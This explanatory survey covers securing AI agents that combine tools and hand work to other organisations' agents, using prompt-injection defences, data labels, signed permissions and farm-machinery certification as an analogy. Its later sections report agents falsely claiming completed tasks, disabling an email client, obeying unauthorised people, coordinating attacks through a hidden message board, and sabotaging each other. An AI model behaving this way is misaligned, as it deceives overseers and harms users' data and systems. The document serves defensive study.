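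In some ways, the experiment made attacks easier than they would be in ordinary use. The Google DeepMind researchers switched off the Gemini models' separate defences against prompt injection. They also chose mostly harmless goals, so a model could not resist just by recognising a harmful act. The attacker received a score after every attempt. R's developer would not get scores from the firm, but could practise on a copy of the same host before attacking.

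### The same attacks on seven hosts

Testing only the model misses the host's effect on safety. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tried each of four kinds of tool poisoning on seven hosts. The attacks aimed to read sensitive files, record the user's activity, disguise a link and run a script from the internet. Of the 28 combinations of host and attack, 16 ended safely, seven ended in partial success for the attack and five in complete success. Four of those five involved the code editor Cursor.

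Some of the protection came from the host program. Two hosts run in a text terminal, which could not display a link with a hidden destination whatever the model wrote. In other cases the model refused, as when Claude Desktop's model would not read the sensitive files. A firm that changes its model has to test such refusals again, but the terminal will still be unable to display those links. The hosts did not all run the same model, so the results don't isolate the effect of the host. The versions tested are also now a year old.

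### Varying one ingredient at a time

When an assembled agent fails a test, the result doesn't show which combination caused the failure. *Unsafe Only in Combination* describes CCL-Bench, a method for turning existing security tests into matched versions that vary untrusted text, private data and outward channels separately. If each can be present or absent, there are eight versions.

Suppose an attack succeeds in 27% of runs with all three present and in 2% of runs in each of the other seven versions. To find the risk that arises only from the combination, the tester starts with the 27%, subtracts the three versions with two ingredients, adds back the three with one, and subtracts the version with none:

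27 − (2 + 2 + 2) + (2 + 2 + 2) − 2 = 25 percentage points.

The firm could test the contract mail in a similar way, by replacing D's documents with dummy text, R's reply with a fixed number, or M with a tool that saves the mail instead of sending it. If each replacement stops the leak on its own, the firm can restrict whichever of the three is easiest to restrict in real use.

### Restricting what each tool can touch

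Testing can miss an attack, so the firm also needs limits that work even when the model has been fooled. The simplest limits apply to one tool at a time. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a tool that writes a file, as its description promises, but also reports the file's size to a metrics service. They propose to control such effects in five steps:

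1. A program analyses the tool's code and lists its effects, such as writing files or using the network.
2. The developer puts a small sandbox around each effect, and the program checks that none is missing.
3. The tool server sends the list of effects to the host when they connect.
4. Before each call, the host compares the list with the firm's policy. If it allows the call, it sends limits for that call, such as a single folder.
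5. The sandboxes enforce those limits while the tool runs.

A sandbox around a whole server usually has one fixed policy, while this method can allow an effect in one task and forbid it in the next. It is harder to use with a stranger's tool, because the developer has to cooperate and the host needs proof that the server is running the code that the program analysed. Adam and colleagues designed it mainly for careless or confused developers and tried it on one real tool server.

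Knowing more about a tool can also lead to unnecessary refusals. *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports that detailed evidence from a tool's code sometimes revealed powerful but legitimate abilities, which ToolGuardian's policies then restricted or rejected.

Limits on individual tools don't stop harmful combinations of them. Adam and colleagues saw Claude Haiku 4.5 copy a configuration file containing a secret key into a new project and then publish the whole project. The user had asked for both steps, and both tools worked as described. To prevent the leak, the host would have had to track the key after the first tool copied it.

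### Labels that follow the data

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that labels tools and data by sensitivity, from Public through Internal and Confidential to Restricted. A session takes the highest level of anything in it, and that level never drops. An agent may read public documents and post a summary to a chat service. But if it first reads salary data that must stay inside the organisation, the system blocks the post and ends the session.

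The system also checks the planned set of tools before the session starts. The researchers tested this on 32 tools governed by 16 policies. The default mode, which stops tools with different sensitivity levels from working together, blocked 79.2% of pairs of policies and 95.5% of groups of three. A looser mode, which lets levels mix as long as nothing above Public can leave the organisation, blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of groups of three.

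These percentages depend on how the researchers distributed the labels, and many of the blocked combinations may be ones nobody needs. The email policy is a clearer problem because it was incompatible with every other policy in the catalogue. Under those labels, the firm could not send its contract mail, even though the supplier is a party to the contract.

The system checks the whole set because three tools can conflict even when no two of them do. If one tool may run only in network zones A and B, another only in B and C, and a third only in A and C, every pair shares a zone but all three do not. The other rules can also cause such a conflict, although Schneider and colleagues write that only zones can. In the looser mode, suppose one tool sends data out, another handles Internal data, and a third handles only Public data but imposes a strict ban on anything else crossing the boundary.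 Each pair passes, but the three together fail because only the full set combines Internal data, a tool that can send it out, and a ban on sending it.

### The contract mail under ChainCaps

One sensitivity level cannot express "the supplier may receive this, but nobody else outside the firm may". Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, instead give every value a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool combines values, the result keeps only the destinations that all of them permit:

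*B*(result) = Pass(tool) ∩ *B*(first input) ∩ *B*(second input) ∩ …

Here *B* is a value's budget. Each tool has a manifest, a file describing what the tool does with data, and Pass(tool) is the widest budget the manifest allows for the tool's results. Before a tool sends anything, the host checks that every value that contributed to the message permits the destination.

Suppose the firm decides that the contract may go to the employee's screen and the supplier's mail address, while exchange rates may go anywhere.

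| Step | Value | Where it may go |
|---|---|---|
| R returns the rate | 0.90 | Anywhere |
| D returns the contract | 400,000 dollars | Employee, supplier |
| The model converts the amount | 360,000 euros | Employee, supplier |
| M mails the supplier | 360,000 euros | Host allows it |
| M copies in a second address | 360,000 euros | Host blocks it |

If R's reply contained an instruction to copy in a second address, the model might obey it, but the host would still block the mail because no step can add a permitted destination. Jiang and colleagues prove that when the host allows a delivery without a special exception, every source that contributed data permitted that destination from the start.

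The table has the agent fetch the rate before it reads the contract because ChainCaps can't determine which words in the model's context influenced its next call, so it treats all of them as influences. Once the agent has read the contract, anything it writes may go only to the employee or the supplier. If R's manifest correctly lists R's server as a destination, the host would then refuse to send even "USD/EUR" and a date to that server.

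The firm could make the agent call R before D, or issue a signed permission that covers only that one request. Adding R's server to the contract's budget would also work, but the agent could then send R the whole contract if R ever accepted free text. The refusal is reasonable because even a currency pair and a date can encode the contract's value.

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with five models on 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks. Without ChainCaps, attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. With it, they succeeded in 0% to 4.8%, and the agents still completed 96% to 100% of the ordinary tasks. But on a harder set of ordinary tasks, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45%, or 20% when the host reset the budget between tasks. Most of the remaining successful attacks used scripts or system commands to move data where ChainCaps could not track it. All five models are older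 than the current ones.

### What protection costs in completed tasks

The second half of *Unsafe Only in Combination* proposes a more selective defence, called an interaction-barrier shield. It stores dangerous combinations as weighted hyperedges, which are the arrows with several starting points used in the closure calculation. When a tool call would complete such a combination, the shield looks for the smallest change that makes the call safe. For the contract mail, it might remove the second address and allow the rest of the mail to be sent.

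Across tasks from three benchmarks, the shield reduced attack success from 27.03% to 1.18%. Two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, use attacks written in advance, and Kurakin and colleagues consider such tests too easy for current models. An attacker who adapted to the shield might succeed more often. On tasks where the right action depends on context, the shield left agents more useful than defences that track data flows did. This is encouraging, but a firm can't infer from it how many of its own tasks would fail.

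*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system that sets a coding agent's maximum permissions for a task before the agent reads any of the project's files, so text in those files can't influence those permissions. The injected action took place in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under three other permission schemes. The agents completed 68 of the 75 repairs. Some of the seven failures may have been unrelated to the limits, since coding agents also fail without them.

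Completion rates can also overstate how much a defence reduces an agent's useful work. *The Verifier Tax*, by Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, therefore counts safe and unsafe successes separately. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 15 of those 80. With limits in place, it completes 70 and breaks no rules. The total has fallen by ten, but the number of tasks completed without breaking a rule has risen from 65 to 70.

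### Who writes the policy

Each of these limits works only if someone has decided which data may go where. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, derive such rules from a hazard analysis, a method engineers use in aviation. They identify the people the agent could affect, ask what each could lose, and work back to the behaviour that would cause the loss.

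One example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books a private medical appointment that overlaps with a meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, giving the appointment as the reason. The agent discloses private information even though there is no attacker and each tool does its job. The analysis produces two requirements: notices must leave out private reasons, and everyone invited must be told about a change.

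Doshi and colleagues turn such requirements into four kinds of rule. The host blocks some data flows, requires others, allows harmless ones without asking, and asks the user about the rest. A requirement can matter as much as a ban, because an agent that never sent a notice would leak nothing but would leave people waiting in an empty room. The researchers also used a program to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length in a simplified model of the agent. It quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them.

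The hazard analysis is slow, careful work, and it suits an agent with a narrow job. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to such agents because precise safety requirements are hard to state for an agent that might do anything. An agent that adds third-party tools during a task is harder to analyse. The firm could instead write rules for kinds of tools, such as "any tool that sends data outside", and refuse tools it cannot classify.

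Schneider and colleagues would have a central security team set the levels and minimum requirements, and have developers write the policies for their own tools. Developers know their tools best, but they have a reason to choose permissive labels. Inside one company, the security team can overrule them. But R's developer doesn't work for the firm, so the firm would have to check R's label itself or pay someone to do so. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that an open market would need some further way to establish trust in labels.

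Software can do part of the work of writing checks. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policies into checks that run before each tool call without using a language model. It notes that when people write such checks by hand, the policy engineer replaces the model as the bottleneck. The checks rely on what the user wrote and what tools returned, and ignore the model's claims. This helps when the model has been misled, but the checks would still treat a false reply from R as fact.

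### One wrong label is enough

ChainCaps worked much worse with poor manifests. In one comparison, it blocked every attack and let every ordinary task through when experts wrote the manifests. With manifests written using a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of attacks. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3% and also stopped half of the ordinary tasks.

Even a high blocking rate can be misleading, as Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, points out. If the label on each confidential source is wrong with probability *p*, and there are *M* independent labels, the chance that at least one of them leaves a way out is

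1 − (1 − *p*)ᴹ.

With an error rate of 8%, the labels block 92% of attacks regardless of the number of tools. But the chance that at least one confidential source is mislabelled, leaving an opening for attack, is 22% in a catalogue of 10 tools with three confidential sources, and 99% in a catalogue of 200 tools with 60.

Real mistakes are less independent than this. Karunanithi had 15 language models write labels, and a model that was too permissive about one source tended to be too permissive about others. At the same 8% error rate, a catalogue of 200 tools would then be equivalent to about five independent decisions, and the chance of at least one opening would fall to about 35%. But a catalogue with any openings would have about 14 on average, compared with about five if the mistakes were independent.

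On 114 real tools from four tool servers, the models' labels blocked 89% of attacks, but 9 of the 15 catalogues still had at least one opening. An attacker would have to find an opening and get the agent to use it before any data leaked. Even so, a firm should ask how many of its confidential sources have a way out, as well as what share of attacks its system blocks.

Showing models the firm's written policy helped the strongest ones most. Three frontier models granted too much in 27 of 57 decisions when they saw only a tool's name and description, and in none of the 57 when they also saw the policy. By the formula for clean trials, the error rate with the policy could still be as high as about 5%, and possibly higher because the decisions were not independent. Even so, a firm with a clear policy and no specialist could reasonably let a strong model draft the labels and have a person check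 the confidential sources.

### Harm that the rules allow

Correct labels can't prevent every harmful act. If R returned a rate of 0.80 instead of 0.90, the agent would tell the supplier that the contract was worth 320,000 euros. The message would go to the right person through the right tool, and ChainCaps would allow it. A second source of exchange rates would catch the mistake, but someone would have to think of adding one.

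*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared several defences and found the same kind of remaining harm. Its strictest monitor limits each action to what the user's task requires, but it still let through false statements in a report the agent was supposed to write and harmful links in an email it was supposed to send. Tighter checks on recipients and file names could not fix this, because the harm was in the content.

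The monitor stopped most attacks. In tests with two small, older models, one model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of attack runs, and the monitor let an attack through in 1.3%. For the other model, the figures were 84% and 7.7%. The quality of the checks made a large difference. Of 33 working variants of the attacks, a monitor with simple checks on a call's details would have admitted 18, a monitor with more careful checks would have admitted six, and the strictest monitor would have admitted only one.

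### Asking a person

A person can judge content that a monitor cannot, but people get tired of being asked. If a reviewer refuses nine out of ten harmful requests, judging each independently, a hijacked agent that makes ten such requests has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved. Having the host automatically refuse every request after the third reduces that chance to 27%, but could stop a legitimate task that needs a fourth approval.

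Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who becomes less attentive as requests accumulate. With no monitor behind the reviewer, a fully compromised model eventually got a severe action approved in every run. Human review was more useful when added to the strictest monitor. When the host asked for approval of riskier actions in sessions that had read outside text, average harm fell by 62%. This required an average of 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. The researchers chose the reviewer's error rates, so the results show how fatigue could matter but don't measure how much it does.

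The design of the approval request matters too. Huang and colleagues found that the approval windows in Claude Desktop and Cline, a coding assistant, hid parts of long values, so a user had to scroll sideways to see stolen data in a call. Doshi and colleagues would ask for approval only when a decision could lead to a real loss. For the contract mail, one request showing every recipient and the amount would probably be enough. The employee could spot a strange address at once but might miss a wrong exchange rate.

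## Accepting another organisation's agent

The limits described so far work because the firm's host makes all the tool calls and can refuse any of them. The host loses that control when the firm's agent hands part of the job to an agent that another organisation runs.

Suppose the supplier's staff read German, and the employee wants the mail to include a German translation of the contract's payment clauses. The firm's agent finds T, a translation agent run by a company the firm has never dealt with, and sends it the clauses. T looks up terms in its own glossary tool and passes the hardest legal phrases to U, a specialist agent at a third company.

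R needed only a currency pair and a date, but T needs the text it translates. T also chooses its steps separately for each job, so the tools or agents it will use for an eleventh translation can't be predicted from ten good test translations. Its maker can replace the underlying model at any time without changing T's name, address or price.

In the closure calculation, T both brings in outside text and can send data out, so D and T are an unsafe pair even without M. ChainCaps would block the transfer to T because the contract may go only to the employee and the supplier. To allow it, the firm would have to add T as a permitted destination, and the firm's host could not track the text after T received it.

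### Agent2Agent and the agent card

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for handing work from one agent to another, whereas MCP covers an agent's use of tools. Google released A2A in April 2025, and its maintainers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A.

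A job for T would go like this:

1. The firm's host fetches T's agent card, usually from a fixed path on T's domain. The card is a file that lists T's name, description, skills, network addresses and login requirements.
2. The model reads the card and decides whether T suits the job. The standard doesn't define what any skill means, so "legal translation" means whatever T's maker intends.
3. The host sends the clauses. T either replies at once or opens a task with an identifying number.
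4. The host follows the task through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed", then collects the translation.

T never has to reveal its tools, memory, model or plan. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this "opaque execution". It lets companies connect agents they built in different ways, and it protects trade secrets. But the firm learns about the job only from T's own reports. The firm can ask T to cancel the job, though the specification doesn't guarantee that cancelling will succeed.

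Signing a card is optional. A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed exactly this card. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the network address. Checking the signature detects this attack only if the host already knows which key to expect, because the impostor can sign the copy with a new key.

The firm still has to decide whether to deal with the organisation behind the key. The signature doesn't cover T's model, tools or subcontractors, and a signed card can contain false claims or text written to steer the model that reads it.

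Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, looked for such text in practice. They probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. The probe would have missed agents on private networks, so the results describe public A2A agents better than use inside companies. Two people judged 282 of the cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent and contained the claim that the agent "should be the top recommendation". The reviewers read only the cards, so an agent with a card they judged benign could still behave badly.

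The researchers then asked nine language models to pick out the 28 doubtful cards. GPT-5.5 found 25 and wrongly flagged 14 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 found all 28 but also flagged nearly half of the benign cards. On 260 invented hostile cards, detection ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% depending on the model. A host can therefore screen cards automatically, but the firm should first test its chosen model on both benign and hostile cards.

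### Signed requests and signed payments

Online shops face the reverse problem of deciding whether to trust a stranger's agent that tries to buy something. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Visa vets an agent before giving it a signing key, as VentureBeat reports. The agent then signs its requests to the shop.

Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, checks an agent's request on the shop's behalf. Cloudflare confirms that a signature is present and looks up the agent's public key in Visa's directory. It checks that the request hasn't expired, that its one-time code hasn't been used before, and that a label marks it as browsing or paying. It then rebuilds the signed text and verifies the signature. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same foundation.

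Visa writes that this process ensures that "the request, and thus the agent" is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. The checks support this claim about the request, but they don't justify extending it to the agent, because an agent that has just obeyed a planted instruction would still sign with its genuine key. Any assurance about the agent's behaviour has to come from Visa's earlier vetting.

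The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with what an agent may buy. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced its transfer to an industry group that develops login standards. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. If the employee is away when the agent hires T, the purchase works as follows:

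1. Beforehand, the employee approves an "open mandate" on a screen that no language model controls. It might allow one translation for at most 40 euros within the next hour, and it includes the agent's public key.
2. T's company signs an offer to translate the clauses for 30 euros.
3. The firm's agent signs a "closed mandate" for that exact offer.
4. The seller and the payment companies check the closed mandate against the employee's limits, using ordinary code.
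5. They return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

If hostile text led the agent to accept a price of 400 euros, the payment would fail. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes a companion scheme called Verifiable Intent, which lets banks and sellers confirm what the user approved without relying on anyone's private logs.

AP2 also forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the first attempt was rejected. Because the agent bound by this rule may itself be hostile, a careful payment company would keep its own record of used mandates. Neither scheme limits what T does with the clauses, and the current version of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

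### Passing on a narrower permission

Suppose the firm keeps the contract on a document server, and every agent must present a signed permission to read any of it. Each agent can pass on part of its permission but cannot widen it.

| Permission | May read | Expires | Further handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to the firm's agent | The contract | 17:00 | 2 |
| The firm's agent to T | The payment clauses | 15:00 | 1 |
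| T to U | Three legal phrases | 14:10 | 0 |

Each permission names its recipient and includes the permission it was derived from. When U asks for the phrases, the server checks every signature back to the employee, confirms that no permission is broader than the one before it, and requires U to prove that it holds the right key. The server's log then shows on whose authority U read the text.

To withdraw T's permission, the firm marks it as cancelled on the server. U's permission fails too, because it includes T's. The server must check for cancellations at every request. If it can't, short expiry times limit how long the cancelled permissions keep working. Cancellation can't recover text that T or U has already read.

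T can also bypass the chain by copying the phrases into an ordinary message to U. The firm's server would receive no request from U, and the log would record only that T had read the clauses. The chain therefore protects the server well but gives little control over text that has left the server.

No settled standard covers chains of agents that span organisations. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes an identity card, signed by a global registry, that fixes the most an agent may ever do and how far it may delegate. The agent's identifier depends partly on its code package, so the card is tied to the code as well as to a company name. Trujillo's individual draft, *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (2026), proposes verifiable chains of agents that start other agents, with explicit approval for work across organisations. A FIDO Alliance working group, first chaired by members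 from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is studying how users delegate to agents.

A2A lets an agent ask for more authority. If T needs another document, it can put the task into a state called "auth required" and explain why. The firm's agent can then approve, refuse or ask the employee. Ghumare explains that entering this state grants no authority by itself, and that any password or access token should go directly to the agent that needs it, since every agent that relays it could read it.

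### What the firm can see of T

With all these measures in place, the firm could establish some facts about the translation and would have to take T's word for others.

| Question | What the firm can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who offers T? | The domain and the key that signed the card | That the company is honest |
| What did T receive? | The host's and server's own logs | Nothing further |
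| What did the job cost? | The signed offer and receipt | Nothing further |
| Who else saw the clauses? | Requests made to the firm's server | That T sent no copies |
| Which model and tools did T use? | Only what T's maker discloses | Almost everything |
| Did T delete the text? | T's reply | That the reply is true |
| Is the translation right? | A second translation or a bilingual reader | Whatever nobody compares |

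The firm has good evidence of what crossed its own boundary and what result it received, but hardly any of what happened in between. For that part, a contract with T's company may matter more than another signature.

### What agents have done to one another

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) show in *Agents of Chaos* why an agent's own report is weak evidence. They ran six agents with memory, email accounts and command-line access, and connected them to chat servers shared with people and other agents. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

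The study describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, accepted false identities and passed unsafe practices to other agents. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email client to protect confidentiality, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone.

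The researchers gave the agents unusually free access, with no restrictions on tools, and looked for failures rather than measuring how often they occur. They also report failed attacks, such as a request for help with email spoofing that an agent refused. The study therefore doesn't show how likely T is to fail, but it does show that the firm should check any claim of "completed" and that a display name isn't a good reason to obey a message.

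A larger incident shows how agents can influence each other. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while seeking answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents used filenames in a compromised package manager as a message board, where they shared ways to break in. In its reasoning, one agent cited its peers' actions as grounds to continue. OpenAI unknowingly cleared the board, and the agents later set it up again. OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring and weakened the models' refusals for the test, and Anderson notes that agents that found the board were probably already trying to cheat.

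The hacking group GTG-1002 split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Like those agents, T's company sees only part of the job. It receives a few clauses and can't tell what the whole job is for, so it has to trust the firm as well.

Both cases involved agents built on one company's models, so they are only indirect evidence about agents from different organisations. In a slightly closer test, Anthropic put Claude agents in a shared codebase with conflicting instructions, such as converting the same program into different programming languages. The agents often escalated to extreme actions, including sabotage. Agents from rival companies could have conflicting instructions without anyone planning it.

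Anderson also warns that instances of the same model may fail together, and recommends monitors from a different model family. The same applies to the translation, because a second agent built on T's model may repeat T's mistake and appear to confirm it.

### Reputation, bonds and attestation

A reputation score would let the firm learn from T's earlier customers. Its main weakness is fake identities. T's maker could invent 200 customers, have each buy a 30-euro translation and leave top ratings. If the marketplace takes a 10% fee, this costs only 600 euros, since the rest of the money returns to T's maker. A maker with a bad score can also start again under a new name. Even honest ratings cover only what customers notice, which would include clumsy German but probably not a copied contract. Old ratings also describe T as it was before its maker last replaced the model.

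A bond is money that T's maker deposits and loses if someone proves misconduct. It deters deliberate theft only if

*qB* > *G*,

where *B* is the bond, *q* the chance that someone proves the theft, and *G* the gain from it. Suppose a rival would pay 5,000 euros for the clauses, and the chance of proof is 5%. The bond would have to exceed 100,000 euros, which nobody will deposit to win a 30-euro job. Fear of losing future customers adds to the deterrent, but small stakes remain the main weakness. Bonds work better against failures that are easy to prove. If T takes the money and delivers nothing, *q* is close to 1 and a bond of little more than 30 euros is enough. No bond will stop an honest maker's agent from obeying a planted instruction.

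Attestation shows the firm what software the other organisation's agent is running now, whereas provenance shows who built a package. Some processors can load a program into a protected area and sign a hash of it, which the firm compares with the hash of a reviewed version. This could reveal a replaced model if the model runs inside the protected area. The hash doesn't cover any model, glossary or other service that the agent calls elsewhere.

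The main weakness of this kind of attestation is that it does not show how T will behave. A genuine, unaltered T can still mistranslate a clause or follow a hostile instruction. Attestation is much more useful when combined with a review of the code. If the reviewer found that the program can send data only back to the customer, the firm would have reason to believe that T keeps no copies. T would then have to work without U, or U would also need to be attested and reviewed.

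For an ordinary translation, a small bond and a score based on verified purchases may be enough. For the contract, the firm would do better to share less information with T. Its host could replace the names and amounts with placeholders before sending the clauses, then restore them afterwards. T's maker might still guess the parties from an unusual clause, so someone who knows the contract should read the redacted text before the host sends it.

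## Writing certificates for parts that will meet unknown partners

So far the firm has had to judge R, M and T itself, either individually or in combinations it tested beforehand. A certificate for each tool that covered its use alongside other tools would save the firm work, but the certifier would have to write it without knowing which tools those would be. Makers of farm machinery have the same problem, because a farmer may hitch one company's baler to another company's tractor without telling either company.

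### A baler that controls the tractor

A round baler rolls cut grass or straw into bales. When a bale is full, the driver has to stop while the baler wraps it in net and drops it. Tractor Implement Management (TIM) lets the baler handle part of this routine by sending commands to the tractor. Future Farming's *Growing number of brands get AEF TIM certification* (2020) lists what an implement can control: hydraulic valves, the clutch that powers the implement, the rear linkage, forward and reverse, starting and stopping, and ground speed. A TIM baler can stop the tractor when a bale is full and open its own tailgate with the tractor's hydraulics, but in 2020 the law still restricted it from setting the tractor moving again.

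Manufacturers had shown similar systems in 2009, but these worked only between machines of the same make. The Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF), which seven manufacturers and two associations founded in 2008, turned the idea into a shared scheme. AEF's *TIM* (2019) explains that an implement can control the tractor only if communication is secure, so AEF added digital certificates based on standards already proven in electronic banking. Certification opened in December 2019.

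According to AEF's *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)*, a product goes through these steps:

1. The maker signs a document appointing an employee, who decides which colleagues may request certificates.
2. The maker installs a development certificate, so that it can test the product with other machines.
3. A test laboratory checks that the product follows ISO 11783, the standard for data exchange between tractors and implements, and AEF's own guidelines.
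4. The maker installs a production certificate and the final software. The laboratory or the maker itself then carries out a second certification.
5. When a farmer first connects the baler to a tractor, each machine checks the other's certificate, and they exchange a shared key. They check the key again every time the combination starts.

If a check fails, TIM stays off and the driver has to operate the tractor. A missing certificate therefore causes the farmer some inconvenience but doesn't stop the work.

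### What AEF leaves to the makers

The first certified products came from SDF Group, Krone and Kubota, and the scheme has since spread beyond balers. World Agritech's *AutoTrac on mixed fleets now easier to use* (2022) reports that John Deere's guidance system can steer any make of tractor with certified TIM guidance. AEF lists certified products in a database for registered users, so its test events are the easiest public indication of the scheme's size. AEF's *Fall Plugfest 2025* (2025) reports TIM tests with six servers (the tractor side) and 11 clients (the implement side).

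AEF requires certified products to meet safety standards, but makers submit a declaration that they alone are responsible for safety and that AEF only provides a framework for compatibility. A TIM certificate is therefore good evidence that a tractor will interpret a baler's commands correctly, but weaker evidence that the commands will be safe, particularly since the maker may carry out the final certification itself.

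The conformance test covers one product at a time. AEF's *Conformance Test* describes it as a check that a product supports a specific function, and five independent laboratories can run it. A farmer can then select a tractor, a terminal and an implement in AEF's database to see which functions all three support. The database compares each product's certified functions, so nobody needs to have tried the three machines together.

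Makers still test many combinations. AEM's *AEF Plugfest* (2024) reports that engineers from more than 90 manufacturers ran over 3,000 compatibility tests at one three-day event. AEF's *Machine Plugfest 2025* (2025) reports that about 100 people tested mixed-brand TIM combinations in the field in June 2025. The six servers and 11 clients at the autumn event form 66 pairs, few enough to test every one, while the 21,643 tool servers that Kraishan found in the official MCP registry form about 234 million pairs.

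A machine can also differ from its database entry. AEF has demonstrated a function called INFO that shows which functions a machine currently supports. A host needs something similar for R, because R's live server may have changed since it was listed.

### Guarantees with conditions

A TIM certificate is either valid or invalid. A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, also states what a product guarantees and under which conditions. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues explain the idea with a TIM baler in *WAP* (2021), which first appeared in 2015. At the time, TIM products worked only in fixed pairs that their makers had analysed together.

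A ConSert works like the assume-guarantee contracts described earlier, but it can offer several levels of guarantee. Its assumptions about other products are called demands. It can also depend on runtime evidence, the yes-or-no result of a check during use, such as whether a GPS position lies within a certain area. Safety experts or an independent body examine the whole argument beforehand, including what follows if each demand is met, and the machines later check only whether the conditions hold.

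One hazard in the example is a tractor that starts moving by itself while it should be standing still. ISO 25119, the safety standard for farm machinery, grades protection against such hazards from *a*, the least demanding level, to *e*. Near housing, where bystanders might be exposed for 1% to 10% of operating time, the example requires level *d*. Elsewhere the exposure is 0.1% to 1%, and level *c* is enough. The baler can therefore offer three guarantees:

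1. Full automation anywhere, with level *d* protection against the tractor starting by itself.
2. Full automation in certain areas only, with a medium level of protection.
3. Very limited operation, with no automatic steering and no automatic start from standstill.

The certificate expresses each guarantee as a logical function of demands and runtime evidence. In a simplified version, the functions might be:

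```
Guarantee 1 = tractor offers level d
Guarantee 2 = tractor offers level c or better
              AND position is away from housing
Guarantee 3 = always available
```

The machines join their certificates in the field, starting with the devices that depend on no others, such as a scanner that measures the crop ahead. Each device evaluates its own conditions and passes its guarantees to the devices that rely on it, until every demand of the baling program has been checked against the guarantees it receives. With a level *c* tractor, the baler would offer guarantee 2 in an open field but only guarantee 3 beside a playground, where the driver would have to do more of the work.

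The method requires manufacturers to agree on two things. They need a shared vocabulary, because software can't match a demand with a guarantee if two makers define "starts by itself" differently. They also need to agree on who is responsible for the whole combination. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues assume that it is the maker of the application, in this case the baler, and that this maker analyses the hazards of the entire system, including machines it didn't build.

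### How far conditional certificates got

ConSerts were meant as a first, smaller version of the digital dependability identity, a machine-readable file containing a product's safety requirements, the arguments that the product meets them, and the evidence. The maker keeps this file up to date for as long as the product exists. The same paper describes ConSerts as "embryonic" and lacking the necessary maturity.

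*DEIS* (Armengaud, Macher and colleagues, 2017) describes an EU-funded project to develop these identities further. Industrial trials were planned for four uses: monitoring a driver's health, simulating automated driving, exchanging safety information between train and trackside systems, and connecting a cancer-treatment app to hospital records. The TIM scheme, which reached the market, uses a much simpler certificate. It determines whether the baler may control the tractor, but lacks the graded guarantees that would let automation depend on the location.

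ConSerts are also limited to what Armengaud and colleagues call "known unknowns", meaning conditions that engineers foresaw but could not check in advance. This limit matters more for agents than for balers. More ambitious systems would gather new safety evidence during use, or even change their own tests. The most ambitious would repeat the hazard analysis itself at runtime, which the paper calls "today hardly conceivable".

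An agent that finds an unfamiliar kind of tool halfway through a task may need a new hazard analysis, because the tool could bring a hazard nobody has listed. A current language model could draft one within minutes, which was not possible in 2017. The firm would still need some reason to rely on the draft, especially if the same model was about to use the tool.

### A certificate for the contract mail

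No shared vocabulary of this kind exists for agents, but a small certificate for D, M and R shows what one would need to contain. The host takes the place of the baling program because it makes all the tool calls. The certificate assumes that the firm already trusts the companies that run its host, its model and D. It guarantees that the contract's contents reach only the employee and the supplier, and that the amount in the mail is within 1% of the correct figure.

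The agent can work at three levels of automation. It may send the mail unattended, send it after the employee has checked the recipients, text and amount, or only show the amount for the employee to check before sending the mail separately.

| Demand | Unattended | After a check | Show only | Can the host check it during the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R receives one call, with only the employee's chosen currency pair and today's date | Needed | Needed | Needed | Yes |
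| R returns only a number, within 1% of a second source's rate | Needed | Needed | Needed | Yes |
| The session has no tools besides D, M and R | Needed | Needed | Needed | Yes |
| M sends exactly the message it receives, only to the named recipient | Needed | Needed | Not needed | No, if M runs on its developer's machine |
| The list of people who may receive the contract is correct | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | No |
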